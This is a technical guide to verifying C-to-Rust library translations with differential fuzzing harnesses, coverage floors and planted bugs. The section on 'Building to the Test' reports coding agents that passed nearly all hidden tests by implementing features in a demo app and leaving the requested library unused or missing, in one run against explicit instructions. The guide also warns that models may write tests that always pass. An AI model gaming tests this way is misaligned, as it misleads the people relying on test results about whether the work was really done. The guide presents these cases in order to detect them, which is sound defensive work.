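|---|---|---|
| leftpad | 72 | 8 seconds |
| rbtree | 346 | 18 minutes |
| carrays | 618 | 2.5 minutes |
| jccc | 1,394 | 4.7 hours |
| tisp | 3,656 | 6.9 hours |

Chen and colleagues think carrays was faster than rbtree because its functions are smaller. They judged the interfaces of the six smallest programs by hand, writing a safe Rust version of each and looking for simpler types. All six passed. They didn't assess the interfaces of carrays, jccc or tisp, so the evidence that &inator's interfaces are right covers only programs of up to 346 lines of C.

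For now, &inator is probably most useful for checking a handwritten interface for a small library. The harness owner can write the interface, run the tool and look into each difference. That comparison would have revealed the missing parameter in leftpad.

### A safe core behind C wrappers

The C ABI and a safe Rust interface can coexist. The library's logic goes into safe Rust functions, and a thin wrapper for each exported C function converts the arguments, calls the safe function and converts the result back. C programs keep working, the unsafe code stays in the wrappers, and one harness written in C can test the whole library.

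Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe a tool that Intel built around this design. IDEAS translates one function, structure or global variable at a time, starting with those that the others depend on:

1. A language model translates the C into a Rust module marked `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. The compiler rejects any unsafe code in the module, and IDEAS tries again if the build fails.
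2. bindgen writes the C-compatible signature of the wrapper, with an empty body.
3. The model fills in the body. IDEAS rejects the answer unless the signature is still identical to bindgen's, byte for byte.
4. The wrapper replaces the C function in the original library, and IDEAS runs the tests on the mixture of C and Rust. If a test fails, the translation of that function starts again.
5. After the last function, IDEAS removes the wrappers and leaves a library of safe Rust that C programs can no longer call.

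A test failure during this process points to the function IDEAS has just replaced, so it is much easier to investigate than a failure in a finished library. The last step, like ENCRUST's, changes the interface after testing, so the same precautions apply.

On the 80 projects in TRACTOR's second set, IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 73 translations that passed all their tests, and 75 when it could use test results during translation. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 63 and 70. The feedback apparently came from the same tests used for scoring, so the higher figures aren't held-out results.

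IDEAS also tests its structures before anything uses them. For each C structure, the model writes the Rust equivalent, functions that convert in both directions, and a round-trip test like the one suggested earlier for adapters. But the model writes all of this in one response, and Arvinte and Cornelius warn that it could produce converters that do nothing useful or tests that always pass. The harness owner should therefore write the round-trip tests, or at least supply the values they use.

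Converters can also break aliasing between C pointers. The published example converts a linked list by allocating a new node for each old one. If a C caller keeps a pointer to an old node, changes that the Rust code makes to the new list won't be visible through that pointer unless the wrapper copies them back. A harness that compares only the returned list would miss this, so it should also keep a pointer from before the call and read through it afterwards.

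A fixed interface and a clean build are weak evidence that the code works. Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS with Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a command-line program from libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, without running its tests during translation. The translation cost about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 functions, structures and variables, or around $2,500 in total. Every module was free of unsafe code and the program compiled, but `git blame` crashed immediately. One cause was that the code compared two addresses instead of their contents, and several file-system functions were still stubs. Repairing the program took another $6.50 of model use and eight hours of a developer's time. The project's benchmark script then ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on the repository they tried.

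### Checking that the tests reach the core

The two-layer design depends on the wrappers calling the core. In the TRACTOR translation mentioned earlier, the exported wrapper contained a complete implementation of its own and never called the safe function. Okhravi and colleagues say that no automatic check can separate a wrapper that only converts types from one that also contains program logic. Their tool counts operations that need unsafe code, but both kinds of wrapper contain them. IDEAS's checks wouldn't catch the problem either, because the core would be safe, the wrapper's signature would match, and the tests would pass.

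An experiment from web development suggests how this can happen. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component from another web framework as a reusable Angular library. A component has no visible behaviour until an application displays it, so the 222 hidden tests ran against a small demo application. The demo was supposed to call the library, much as a C wrapper is supposed to call the safe core.

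Ma and colleagues ran the experiment 18 times. In six runs, the agents couldn't use the tests, and they delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12, the agents could run the test suite and see the names of failing tests but not their code. One agent ignored the suite and passed 161 tests. The other 11 runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of those 11, the demo contained its own version of at least one major feature, such as sorting or column resizing, and the library's version was unused or missing. One of the seven had no library at all.

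Ma and colleagues then disabled parts of the libraries by replacing functions with ones that do nothing. Two of the runs had passed all 222 tests, including all 29 on resizing columns. When they disabled resizing in the library from the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests still passed. Doing the same to the library from the Claude run made 12 of the 29 fail. They disabled all twelve unused library features they had identified, and the results didn't change.

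All the agents had instructions to build a reusable library. In half of the runs with tests, the prompt also told them to treat the tests as an aid, not the goal. The GPT-5.5 agent used the tests in two of those runs, and both times it still put the features in the demo. The study shows that a near-perfect score and clear instructions are not enough to rule this out. It can't show how often a translator would do it, because it covers only one task and two agents and involves no C or Rust.

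The same test works on a Rust library and is easy to run. Suppose the exported `kv_parse` should call the safe function `parse`, whose interface an earlier section fixed. In a copy of the translation, the harness owner replaces the body of `parse`:

```rust
pub fn parse(_buf: &[u8]) -> Result<Vec<Pair>, OutOfMemory> {
    Ok(Vec::new())
}
```

The owner rebuilds the library with the changed `parse`, leaves the wrapper as it was, and replays the saved inputs. If the wrapper never calls `parse`, every input that passed before will pass again. If one of those inputs now fails, the wrapper must have depended on `parse` for that input.

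Every saved input for which the C code returns at least one pair should fail, because the disabled function always returns an empty list. A single failure doesn't show that the wrapper always relies on the core, since it could call the core for some inputs and use its own code for others. If 1,000 saved inputs produce pairs and only 900 fail, the wrapper handled the other 100 without using the core's output. This test is stricter than the one in *Building to the Test*, where some of the resizing tests could reasonably pass with the function disabled.

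The owner should then repeat the run with a function that always returns `Err(OutOfMemory)`, because a wrapper might fall back to parsing the input itself whenever the core reports an error. Such a wrapper would fail with the empty list but pass with the error. Returning a wrong value is also better than making the core panic, because a panic only shows that the wrapper called the core, not that it used the result.

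A few other precautions make the results easier to interpret:

- Disable one core function at a time, and replay only inputs that call the matching C function. Otherwise, a shared helper can make many tests fail and hide a wrapper that works independently.
- Agree with the reviewer on what the wrapper may do by itself. If it returns early for a NULL pointer, those inputs will pass with the core disabled, and that may be acceptable.
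- If everything still passes, measure whether the inputs reached the core at all. The wrapper may have its own implementation, or the inputs may be too weak to show a difference. Either way, the earlier pass was no evidence that the core works.
- Run the check again on the final version, since a repair can move logic from the core into the wrapper.

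## Building the harness from the C header

Once the team has settled the interface contract, the harness owner can write the harness from the C library alone. The header gives the function names and types, but it doesn't show which calls are legal or which results callers depend on. The owner has to learn those from the documentation, from programs that use the library, and from running the library itself.

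### The procedure

1. List the public functions. Start with the symbols that the compiled C library exports, and add the callback types, constants and global variables in the header. Leave out internal functions, because the translation may not have them.
2. Record each function's preconditions, and note where each one comes from.
3. Decide how to decode the fuzzer's bytes into a valid sequence of calls.
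4. Load the C and Rust libraries separately, so that neither can call the other.
5. Make the same calls on both, starting with the C. Give each library its own copy of any buffer it may write to, and free each result with the library that allocated it.
6. Compare everything that a caller could observe.
7. Before reporting a difference, check that the C has no undefined behaviour on that input.

If the contract is a safe Rust interface, the owner also writes an adapter that exports the C functions. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

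Finding the preconditions takes the most reading. In *No Harness, No Problem*, Sherman and Nagy describe how the harness generator Hopper destroyed the same object twice by calling two cleanup functions from the geometry library libGEOS. The types allowed this, but no correct program would do it, so the resulting crash wasn't a bug in the library. In their evaluation, 40% to 100% of the bugs Hopper reported were false alarms.

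Sheng and colleagues have a language-model agent collect the rules on call order, object lifetimes and arguments from headers, comments and source code. They state the requirement for a function *f* as

*T*|deps(*f*) ∈ *L*(*P*_f)

*T* is the sequence of calls that the harness makes for one input. The set deps(*f*) contains the operations that matter to *f*, such as its initialiser and cleanup function, and *L*(*P*_f) contains the legal sequences of those operations. If we delete the unrelated calls from *T*, the remaining calls must be a legal way to use *f*. For `kv_free`, the relevant operations are `kv_parse` and `kv_free`, and every free must follow one successful parse of the same structure.

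The other preconditions of `kv_parse` are that `buf` points to at least `len` readable bytes and `out` points to a `struct kv`. None of them requires text or UTF-8, so the harness must pass arbitrary bytes. An owner who adds a precondition that the C doesn't have will hide bugs, and other faults in a harness can hide them too. Sheng and colleagues' audit led to repairs of production harnesses, and the repairs exposed two bugs in the libraries, including an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's DES code for over 25 years.

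Loading the libraries separately matters because both export `kv_parse` and `kv_free`. On Linux, a call inside one shared library can reach a function of the same name in another. If the Rust `kv_parse` calls an exported helper and the loader resolves that call to the C version, the harness is partly comparing the C with itself. The short harness at the start avoided the clash by adding `rs_` to the Rust names, which requires editing the translation. `dlopen` can load both libraries as the team will release them, and its `RTLD_LOCAL` option keeps their symbols apart, provided the harness isn't also linked against either one.

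### A harness for `kv_parse`

```c
#include <dlfcn.h>
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>
#include "kv.h"

struct lib {
    int  (*parse)(const char *, size_t, struct kv *);
    void (*release)(struct kv *);
};
static struct lib c_lib, rs_lib;

static struct lib load(const char *path) {
    struct lib l;
    void *h = dlopen(path, RTLD_NOW | RTLD_LOCAL);
    if (!h) abort();
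    l.parse   = dlsym(h, "kv_parse");
    l.release = dlsym(h, "kv_free");
    if (!l.parse || !l.release) abort();
    return l;
}

int LLVMFuzzerInitialize(int *argc, char ***argv) {
    c_lib  = load("./libkv_c.so");
    rs_lib = load("./libkv_rs.so");
    return 0;
}

/* NULL matches only NULL, never an empty string. */
static int same_text(const char *a, size_t a_len,
                     const char *b, size_t b_len) {
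    if (a == NULL || b == NULL)
        return a == b;
    return a_len == b_len && memcmp(a, b, a_len) == 0;
}

static int same_pairs(const struct kv *a, const struct kv *b) {
    if (a->count != b->count)
        return 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < a->count; i++) {
        const struct kv_pair *p = &a->items[i], *q = &b->items[i];
        if (!same_text(p->key, p->key_len, q->key, q->key_len) ||
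            !same_text(p->value, p->value_len, q->value, q->value_len))
            return 0;
    }
    return 1;
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct kv c_out = {0}, rs_out = {0};
    int c_ret  = c_lib.parse((const char *)data, size, &c_out);
    int rs_ret = rs_lib.parse((const char *)data, size, &rs_out);

    if (c_ret != rs_ret)
        abort();
    if (c_ret == 0) {
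        if (!same_pairs(&c_out, &rs_out))
            abort();
        c_lib.release(&c_out);
        rs_lib.release(&rs_out);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The harness passes every input to both libraries unchanged and compares the results every time. If the Rust library returns −1 for the byte 0xFF, the return values differ and the fuzzer saves the input. If the Rust library drops a duplicate key, the counts differ. The loop compares the pairs by position, so it also catches a change in their order. For `b;c=`, the function `same_text` requires a NULL value for `b` and an empty but non-NULL value for `c`. A Rust panic also stops the run, so the fuzzer saves that input too.

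The harness ignores `value_len` when `value` is NULL, because the header doesn't define the length in that case. It also ignores the contents of `out` after a failure. If existing callers read either of these, the contract should define it and the harness should compare it.

The owner should compile the C library with coverage instrumentation. Without it, the fuzzer can't detect which inputs reach new code in the C parser, so it has little to guide its search.

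### Decoding bytes into several calls

Many libraries need more than one call. A user of libcsv sets some options, passes the text to `csv_parse` in pieces of any size, and then calls `csv_fini`. A harness can read the fuzzer's bytes as instructions for doing this:

| Bytes (hexadecimal) | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| `01` | Chooses the parser's options, here `CSV_EMPTY_IS_NULL` |
| `03 61 2C 2C` | Passes three bytes, `a,,`, to `csv_parse` |
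| `01 62` | Passes one byte, `b`, to `csv_parse` |
| End of input | Calls `csv_fini` |

With either version, the callbacks should report the field `a`, a NULL field, the field `b` and the end of the row. Because the fuzzer chooses where to split the text, it also tests whether the parser preserves its state between calls. If a length byte specifies more text than remains, the harness can pass whatever is left instead of discarding the input.

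Some arguments depend on each other. The image encoder in *Replacing a C library* takes a pointer to the pixels, a height and a stride (the number of bytes per row), so the harness must make sure the pixel buffer is large enough for the height and stride. It can choose these two values within some limit, allocate a buffer of the required size and fill it from the input. Starting with a buffer and rejecting every height and stride that doesn't fit would waste most of the inputs.

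A fuzzer normally runs thousands of inputs in one process, so state left over from one input can affect the next. Sheng and colleagues test the harness by requiring it to run cleanly on all the inputs in succession if each input's calls run cleanly in a fresh process. For a differential harness, both ways of running the inputs should also give the same results. The owner can replay some saved inputs in separate processes and compare the results with those from the long run. If they differ, either the harness or one of the libraries is keeping state between inputs.

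Writing out each run as a transcript of calls and results also helps, as *Replacing a C library* suggests. If the team stores the transcripts with the source code, it can run them as regression tests without a fuzzer.

### Inputs from the Rust types or the C types

Eniser and colleagues' system, FLOURINE, generates a harness in Rust that creates values of the translation's types and runs the translation on them. It also writes those values as JSON, which code added to the original program reads. FLOURINE converts the original program's output to JSON and then to Rust values, and compares these with the translation's output.

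This design needs little code for each new type because most languages can convert ordinary structures to JSON automatically. FLOURINE compares whole program states, including global variables and anything the function changed through a pointer, so it can catch side effects that a comparison of return values would miss.

But it checks a different equation from the one that defines a correct translation. That equation starts with every state *s* of the original program. FLOURINE starts with a state *s′* of the translation, from the set *S′* of states that the Rust types can hold, and checks whether

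*M*( *p*( *M′*(*s′*) ) ) = *p′*(*s′*)

*M* and *M′* are the same conversions as before, to Rust and back. *S′* can't include an input that the Rust types exclude, so the fuzzer never tests one. The comparison also happens after *M* has converted the C result to Rust, so it can't detect differences in anything the Rust type loses, such as the order of pairs in a `HashMap`.

JSON has no notation for NaN or infinity, so a harness needs special handling for those values. FLOURINE only partly supports some Rust types, such as structures with lifetimes, and the check fails if it can't convert a value, as Bai and Palit found when they ran it. The harness also limits the Rust the model can write, because FLOURINE's prompt forbids custom generic types, which the fuzzer can't handle. Eniser and colleagues report average line coverage of 97%, but a fuzzer can run every line of `parse(s: &str)` without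 testing invalid UTF-8.

Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, generate a C harness from the parameters, return types and global variables of the original C functions. The harness turns the fuzzer's bytes into C values, calls the C and Rust versions and compares their outputs. It calls the Rust version through the foreign function interface, with generated code that converts between C and Rust types. Weiss and colleagues chose explicit conversion over JSON because it gives more control over which values correspond.

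A harness built from the C header can pass 7 for an `int` flag even if the Rust version is an enum with three values. The conversion code should report that input as a refusal, or the Rust type will still restrict the test.

A harness generated from C types alone can also miss bugs, because the types leave out the preconditions. An `int *` parameter could point to one number or a thousand. A harness that always supplies one number won't test the rest of the array, and one that supplies too few will cause undefined behaviour. A harness that makes a single call per input can't find a mistake that appears only when `csv_fini` follows `csv_parse`. Weiss and colleagues tested their system on 76 functions in 50 files with an average of 40 lines, so their results provide little evidence about libraries with many interdependent functions.

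The system ignores a run-time error that stops the fuzzer unless only the Rust fails, for example by panicking on an input that the C handles. This doesn't filter out all undefined behaviour, because the C can overflow a signed integer without crashing, and the two outputs may then differ.

The conversion code can also narrow the inputs. SACTOR's model writes an adapter for each idiomatic Rust function. *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example adapter that converts a C string to `&str` before calling the translated function, and panics if the string isn't valid UTF-8. It also panics if the returned Rust string contains a zero byte, which a C string can't represent. A fuzzer that supplied arbitrary C strings would expose the first restriction, but ordinary end-to-end tests might not.

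The C types are the better starting point for a library because existing callers use the C interface. FLOURINE's approach is still convenient for quick checks during repair, as long as another check covers the inputs and distinctions that the Rust types leave out.

### Cando and OGHarn

TRACTOR's Cando tool shows another way to keep the two libraries apart. Its harness for each library names a shared library file and the function to call. A test vector contains the state to pass in, `lib_state_in`, and the state to expect afterwards, `lib_state_out`. The harness defines what those fields mean, so Okhravi and colleagues can use them for arguments, return values or anything else that should match. A vector for `kv_parse` on the input `a;b=` could contain:

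```json
{
  "lib_state_in":  { "buf": [97, 59, 98, 61] },
  "lib_state_out": { "ret": 0, "pairs": [[[97], null], [[98], []]] }
}
```

The vector stores bytes as numbers because a JSON string can't hold arbitrary bytes. `a` is `null` and `b` is an empty list, so the vector keeps NULL distinct from empty.

Cando runs one library at a time, so a crash in one can't affect the other. It compares each result with the recorded state. It doesn't generate inputs, so it can only find bugs that its vectors expose, and it can't detect differences in anything the harness leaves out of `lib_state_out`. The owner can combine it with a fuzzer by running the saved fuzzing inputs through the C library, recording the output states as vectors, and then running those vectors on the Rust library.

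Sherman and Nagy's OGHarn can write some of the C side automatically. It needs the library's headers and a few sample inputs, and builds harnesses as follows:

1. It sorts the functions into initialisers, functions that read input data, functions that process the resulting objects, and functions that only create objects for the others to use. It recognises initialisers by the letters `init` in their names.
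2. It builds a sequence from an initialiser, if there is one, a function that reads data, and usually two to four processing functions.
3. It tries different arguments, such as objects that earlier calls returned, NULL, and numbers like 0, 1, −1 and 64.
4. It discards the harness if it doesn't compile, or if it crashes or triggers a sanitizer on the sample inputs.
5. It also discards the harness if well-formed samples don't reach more of the library's code than malformed ones, or if all the well-formed samples have the same coverage.

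OGHarn produced 1,452 harnesses for 20 libraries. In short fuzzing runs, 38 of the harnesses crashed often or stopped reaching new code, but Sherman and Nagy inspected all 38 and found no misuse of a library. OGHarn's harnesses reached a median of 14% more code than developer-written ones and exposed 41 new bugs, compared with 11 for the developers'.

OGHarn looks for crashes in a single library, so someone still has to add the Rust calls and the comparison. Its harnesses exit early when a function returns an error value, which avoids passing broken objects to later calls. In a differential harness, the comparison has to come before that exit, or the harness won't compare results for inputs that only one version rejects. OGHarn also fills numeric arguments with constants or the size of a nearby buffer, which could miss a fault like the one in `buffer_append_n`. The owner should replace these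 with values from the fuzzer's input wherever the preconditions allow.

A general-purpose agent can also generate tests from the C alone. Arvinte and Cornelius gave a Claude Mythos Preview agent one C project at a time and asked it to cover every branch by calling public functions, without causing undefined behaviour. Across 68 libraries, it reached a median branch coverage of about 91% at a median cost of $4.20 per library. When IDEAS used these tests for feedback during translation, its results were no worse than with tests written by experts. The tests' inputs are fixed, but they could give a fuzzer a good starting corpus.

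### What counts as output

A caller can depend on more than the return value. The owner can use this table to decide what the harness should record:

| Output | What to record |
|---|---|
| Return values | The result of every call, including calls that fail |
| Buffers and structures | Every byte or field that the documentation defines, including any written before an error |
| Callbacks | The order of the calls and all their arguments, with NULL distinct from empty |
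| Errors | Error codes, and `errno` or the message if callers read them |
| Later state | Results of further calls on the same object, and changes to global variables and files |

Filling both copies of a buffer with the same pattern before the call helps the harness detect bytes that one version wrote and the other left unchanged. If the library acts on a callback's return value, for example by stopping on an error, the fuzzer can generate that value too.

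Effects that last after a call returns are easy to overlook. Suppose the contract for `kv_parse` guarantees that the pairs remain valid after the caller reuses `buf`. The harness above would accept a translation whose pairs still point into that buffer, because it compares them before the buffer is reused. To test this, the harness can give each library its own copy of the input, overwrite both copies after the calls, and then compare the pairs. For libraries that write files, TRACTOR's newer test vectors include an archive of every file that the program should create, change or delete.

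In Hassnain's re-test, three checks each missed a bug because they compared only part of the result. SACTOR's check of the poker program used only the exit code. C2SaferRust's version of `head` loses 4,095 bytes of a test file, but the test sends the output to `/dev/full`, where every write fails, and checks only the exit status and error message.

RustMap used the other check on its translation of bzip2. Every file the Rust version compresses starts with 5,000 zero bytes, and the ordinary bzip2 decompressor rejects it. RustMap's check first ran `bzip2recover`, a tool that salvages data from damaged files, and then decompressed the result with the C version. The output passed on RustMap's own test files. A fair check could accept compressed files that differ from the C version's if the documentation promises only that they decompress to the original data. But it should pass them straight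 to the normal decompressor, as a user would.

RustMap also shipped a comparison for its collection of small programs that was too strict to be useful, because it compared entire logs and every program differed. Hassnain ignored differences in spaces, capital letters and floating-point precision, and still found 13 defective programs. A harness can ignore such differences, but it should apply the same rule to both outputs and do nothing that could correct an error in either one.

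### Differences that aren't translation bugs

Some differences come from undefined behaviour in the C code. The harness calls the C library first so that its sanitizers, if it was built with any, can stop the run before the Rust code starts. The undefined-behaviour sanitizer normally prints a warning and continues, so the owner should compile the C code with `-fno-sanitize-recover=undefined` to make it stop. The fuzzer saves these inputs as crashes, and the owner can separate them from real differences by replaying them on the C library alone.

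Running Hassnain's full set of tests for undefined behaviour on every input would be slow, so the owner can run them only on inputs where the two versions differ.

*ENCRUST* uses a weaker filter for eight C libraries. A small driver for each library passes the fuzzer's bytes to the public functions. The system runs each input twice on the C code, drops it if the code crashes or the two outputs differ, and keeps 1,000 inputs per library. An overflow that gives the same wrong answer both times would pass this filter, and the harness could then report a failure in the Rust code for not reproducing that answer. *ENCRUST* also uses the same inputs for repair and for its final score, so the score isn't a held-out result.

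Several independent implementations can help locate the cause. *WFDB-x* (2026) reimplements a C package for physiological recordings in seven languages and compares all seven with the C on generated records. When only some of them differed from the C, the fault was in those versions. When all seven agreed with each other but not with the C, the cause was uninitialised memory, freed memory or integer overflow in the C. Such agreement is a good reason to inspect the C first, but it doesn't prove the C is wrong, because separate translations can share a mistake, as the students' did.

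Floating-point results can differ in the last few digits without a mistake in either version. For four of the systems, Hassnain allowed a difference of one part in a million, or 0.000001 for values below 1. If *x* is the C result and *y* is the Rust result, the rule is roughly

|*x* − *y*| ≤ 10⁻⁶ × max(1, |*x*|)

Under this rule, 0.0000003 and 0 count as equal, which would be a serious error in a library that works with very small quantities. The owner should set the tolerance for each function and handle NaN separately. Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so the obvious code has a hole:

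```c
if (fabs(c_val - rs_val) > tolerance)
    abort();   /* never runs if either value is NaN */
```

If the C returns 5 and the Rust returns NaN, this check passes. Before running it, the harness should report a difference if exactly one of the values is NaN.

The C standard leaves some other values unspecified, so they have no single correct answer. Hassnain didn't count a difference in the neural-network library genann that came from a replacement for `rand()`, since the standard doesn't fix the sequence of random numbers. To test the rest of such a library, the harness can supply the same numbers to both versions. The standard also leaves the padding bytes between structure fields unspecified, so the harness should compare structures field by field instead of by their raw memory.

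*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the verification company Runtime Verification rewrote part of the Linux kernel's USB video driver in safe Rust. The team copied the C parsing code into a standalone library, gave the Rust the same C interface, and compared the outputs field by field. The team also kept the code that counts the entries and allocates the buffer. Giving the parser one large buffer would have been simpler, but a past vulnerability in this parser came from a mismatch between that count and the later writes.

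The fuzzer found a case where the C and Rust calculated different buffer sizes. The C multiplies bits per pixel, width and height as signed 32-bit integers, which can overflow, and then divides by 8. The kernel is built with `-fno-strict-overflow`, which makes the number wrap round, but the harness had compiled the C without that flag, and the compiler had optimised the calculation differently. The difference disappeared when the harness used the kernel's flags. After the team also fixed one mistake in the Rust, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 executions, which covered 93% of the edges (jumps between blocks of code).

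The harness owner should take the compiler flags from the library's real build, including any that affect overflow or the signedness of `char`. If a flag defines the result of an overflow, the Rust translation has to reproduce that result.

The matching buffer sizes were still wrong. At 32 bits per pixel, a buffer 16,384 pixels wide and 8,192 high needs 512 MiB, but the product of those three numbers is exactly 2³², which wraps to zero. The Rust had reproduced a bug in the C, so comparing the two couldn't reveal it. Klaus's team noticed the bug when they looked at the value itself, and reported it to the kernel's maintainers, who had received a report of the same problem ten days earlier.

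## Requiring coverage and testing the harness

A harness built from the C header tests only the code that its inputs reach, and it may run that code without detecting a wrong result. Coverage tools show how much code the inputs reached, but the harness's owner has to plant mistakes in the code to find out how many the harness would detect.

### Functions, lines and edges

Coverage tools can count several things:

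- Function coverage is the share of functions that ran at least once.
- Line coverage is the share of lines that ran.
- Edge coverage is the share of possible jumps between blocks of code that the program took. Branch coverage is similar and counts the possible outcomes of each condition.

Suppose `kv_parse` contains these lines, where `eq` points to the `=` in the current pair, or is NULL if there isn't one:

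```c
size_t value_len = 0;
if (eq != NULL)
    value_len = end - eq - 1;
pair->value_len = value_len;
```

The input `a=1` runs all four lines, so line coverage is 100%. But the program skips the third line only for a key with no `=`, such as `b`. A tester who looks only at line coverage could miss that case, while edge or branch coverage would show that the condition was never false. The gap can be large. In *Syzygy*'s test of Zopfli, branch coverage of the C was 12 percentage points below line coverage.

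Function coverage is much cruder, but it quickly finds functions that no test calls. Function coverage alone would have shown that *His2Trans* never ran `buffer_append_n`.

### Measuring the C as well as the Rust

Suppose a C parser has 200 branches and its Rust translation, which takes a `&str`, has 90. A harness that generates only valid text reaches 88 of the Rust branches (98%) but only 120 of the C branches (60%). A harness that generates arbitrary bytes reaches 184 of the C branches (92%). The extra 64 branches handle bytes that aren't valid UTF-8, which the Rust translation has no code for because a `&str` can't contain them.

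Someone who saw only the 98% would think the test was nearly complete, and reaching the last two Rust branches wouldn't help. Like API coverage, Rust code coverage can rise when a translator drops a feature.

The Rust coverage figure is still necessary because a translation can contain code with no counterpart in the C code. If the Rust switches to a different algorithm for inputs over 4,096 bytes, a fuzzer could cover all of the C code with short inputs and never test that algorithm. Low Rust coverage can also reveal a safe core that the exported wrappers never call.

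Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026), in *Crustify*, use coverage of both languages to guide test writing. Crustify generates Rust bindings, which call the C library instead of replacing it, so its results don't show how well the method works on translations. For each batch of bindings, a language-model agent does the following:

1. It writes tests that run the C function and its Rust wrapper on separate but equivalent inputs. They compare return values, output parameters, buffers and callbacks after each call.
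2. It measures line coverage in the C and in the Rust, leaving out the tests' own code.
3. It adds tests for the uncovered paths that it can reach, and reports the ones it considers unreachable.

For the Git library libgit2, the tests cover 99% of the Rust lines and 46% of the C lines. For the video library ffmpeg, they cover 99% of the Rust and 67% of the C in libavutil, the only part of ffmpeg that Crustify has wrapped so far. The C figures are lower partly because Crustify had wrapped only about 42% of each project's public API.

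Momeu and colleagues also measured git2-rs, a volunteer-maintained binding to libgit2. Its tests cover only 61% of its Rust lines, but they reach almost as much of the C code as Crustify's do (45% against 47%, counting libgit2's bundled dependencies). Rust coverage alone would therefore give a very misleading comparison of how thoroughly the two test suites exercise libgit2.

### A coverage requirement

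The harness owner and the reviewer can agree on a requirement like the following before the repair loop starts.

1. **Call every public function and compare its results.** The list should come from the C library's exported symbols, so that a function missing from the Rust counts as a failure. Each function needs an input on which it succeeds and, if it can fail, one on which it fails.
2. **Set a floor for C coverage.** The floor could be 90% of the branches in each source file. An overall average isn't enough, because a library with ten files of equal size could reach 90% with one file completely untested.
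3. **Write down a reason for each region that the inputs don't reach.** This applies to both languages. In the example above, the byte-level harness would need reasons for 16 C branches. "The fuzzer hasn't found it" is a reason to add an input by hand, not to accept the gap.
4. **Limit the discarded inputs.** The harness should count them by cause, such as undefined behaviour in the C or a broken precondition. The limit could be 1% of all inputs. An input that only the Rust refuses belongs in the acceptance table as a disagreement, so the harness shouldn't discard it at all.

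The coverage figures should include only inputs whose results the harness compared. Otherwise, the harness could run the C code on a string of invalid UTF-8, then discard the string because the adapter can't convert it. The C coverage in the example would still reach 92%, although the harness had compared no results on the extra 64 branches.

A small share of discarded inputs can also include every input of one kind. If a harness discards all inputs with an empty key, and these are 100 of 10,000 inputs, it stays within the 1% limit but never tests empty keys. The reviewer should look at a sample of the discarded inputs as well as their total number.

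No single coverage floor suits every library. Klaus's team reached 93% of the edges in a USB video parser, but fuzzing may reach far fewer in a library with a lot of platform-specific code. Before translation starts, the owner can fuzz the C library alone for a few hours and set the floor based on what remains uncovered. If the floor is set after the Rust exists, it is more likely to be whatever coverage the harness happens to reach.

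The final coverage figures should come from replaying the saved inputs through an instrumented build of each library. libFuzzer's progress log shows the number of edges reached but not the total, so it can't be used to calculate a percentage. Momeu and colleagues compiled the C with a version of clang that uses the same LLVM release as their Rust compiler, so one tool could read the coverage of both.

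### Executed code that nobody checks

A coverage tool marks a line as covered when it runs, even if the line produces the wrong answer. The Unix tool `tail` prints the end of a file, and `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes. Hassnain found that C2SaferRust's translation reads the `-c` option into a new local variable instead of the global one the rest of the program uses, so the command prints the last three lines. A test that ran this command on a file containing one letter and a newline would cover the faulty code and still pass, because the original and the translation would both print the whole file.

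Tests can also run the Rust code without comparing it with the C. Crustify's tests for ffmpeg together cover 99% of the Rust lines, but the tests that compare the Rust with the C cover only 80%. The other tests check internal functions or look for memory errors. They are useful, but a team that wants to know how much of the Rust it has compared with the C should use the 80% figure.

VERT shows how badly a check can fail without anyone noticing. As Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, describe it, the check is a strong one. VERT compiles the original program to WebAssembly, a portable low-level format, and a rule-based tool converts that into Rust. The result is almost unreadable, but it serves as the oracle. A harness gives the oracle and the language model's translation the same input and asserts that their outputs match. It runs in three stages, each with a limit of 120 seconds:

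- **Random testing** runs the harness on generated inputs.
- **Bounded verification** uses Kani, a model checker for Rust, to cover all inputs at once, but only for executions that stay within a set number of loop iterations.
- **Full verification** also proves that no execution can exceed that number.

With the model Claude 2, Yang and colleagues report that 54% of the translations passed random testing and 42% passed bounded verification.

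Hassnain found that none of the 90 bounded-verification passes in VERT's records reached the assertion. Bounded verification ignores any execution that exceeds the loop limit. The released harness first runs the translated function on the fixed value 12, so a function that loops 12 times may exceed a small limit before the harness reaches the comparison. Kani would then report success because it had no execution left to check, which is probably what happened in many of these cases. Hassnain describes 81 of the 90 as vacuous, meaning that the assertion held only because nothing could test it.

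VERT's released command for random testing did no better, because it only replayed saved inputs and nearly all the benchmark programs had none. VERT's records don't show which mode produced the passes, so its developers may have generated inputs properly in their own experiments. Hassnain then fuzzed 36 defective functions with integer arguments for 30 seconds each, and the harness reported failures in 24 of them. Only six of the 24 were real differences on inputs where the C has no undefined behaviour, so the harness also needed to filter out inputs that trigger it.

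A harness owner can find both faults in a few minutes by replacing the comparison with an unconditional failure. In the `kv_parse` harness, this is a call to `abort()` immediately after the two calls to `parse`. Every input should then fail. If the run still passes, the harness never reaches the comparison. A fuzzing report should also state how many inputs the harness compared. With VERT's released command, that number would have been zero for 504 of the 506 programs.

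### Planting bugs

An unconditional failure shows that the harness reaches the comparison, but not which mistakes the comparison would catch. Mutation testing measures this. The tester copies a correct program, changes one small thing, such as `<` to `<=`, and runs the check on the changed copy, called a mutant. The check catches the mutant if it reports a failure. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

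Hassnain used this method to test the re-test's own harnesses, planting bugs in code that had agreed with the C. Each bug replaced an arithmetic or comparison operator, changed a constant by one or, for VERT, did an integer calculation in 32-bit floating point. A bug counted as caught only if the harness detected a wrong output or a crash on an input where the C has no undefined behaviour.

| System | What the harness ran | Planted bugs caught |
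|---|---|---|
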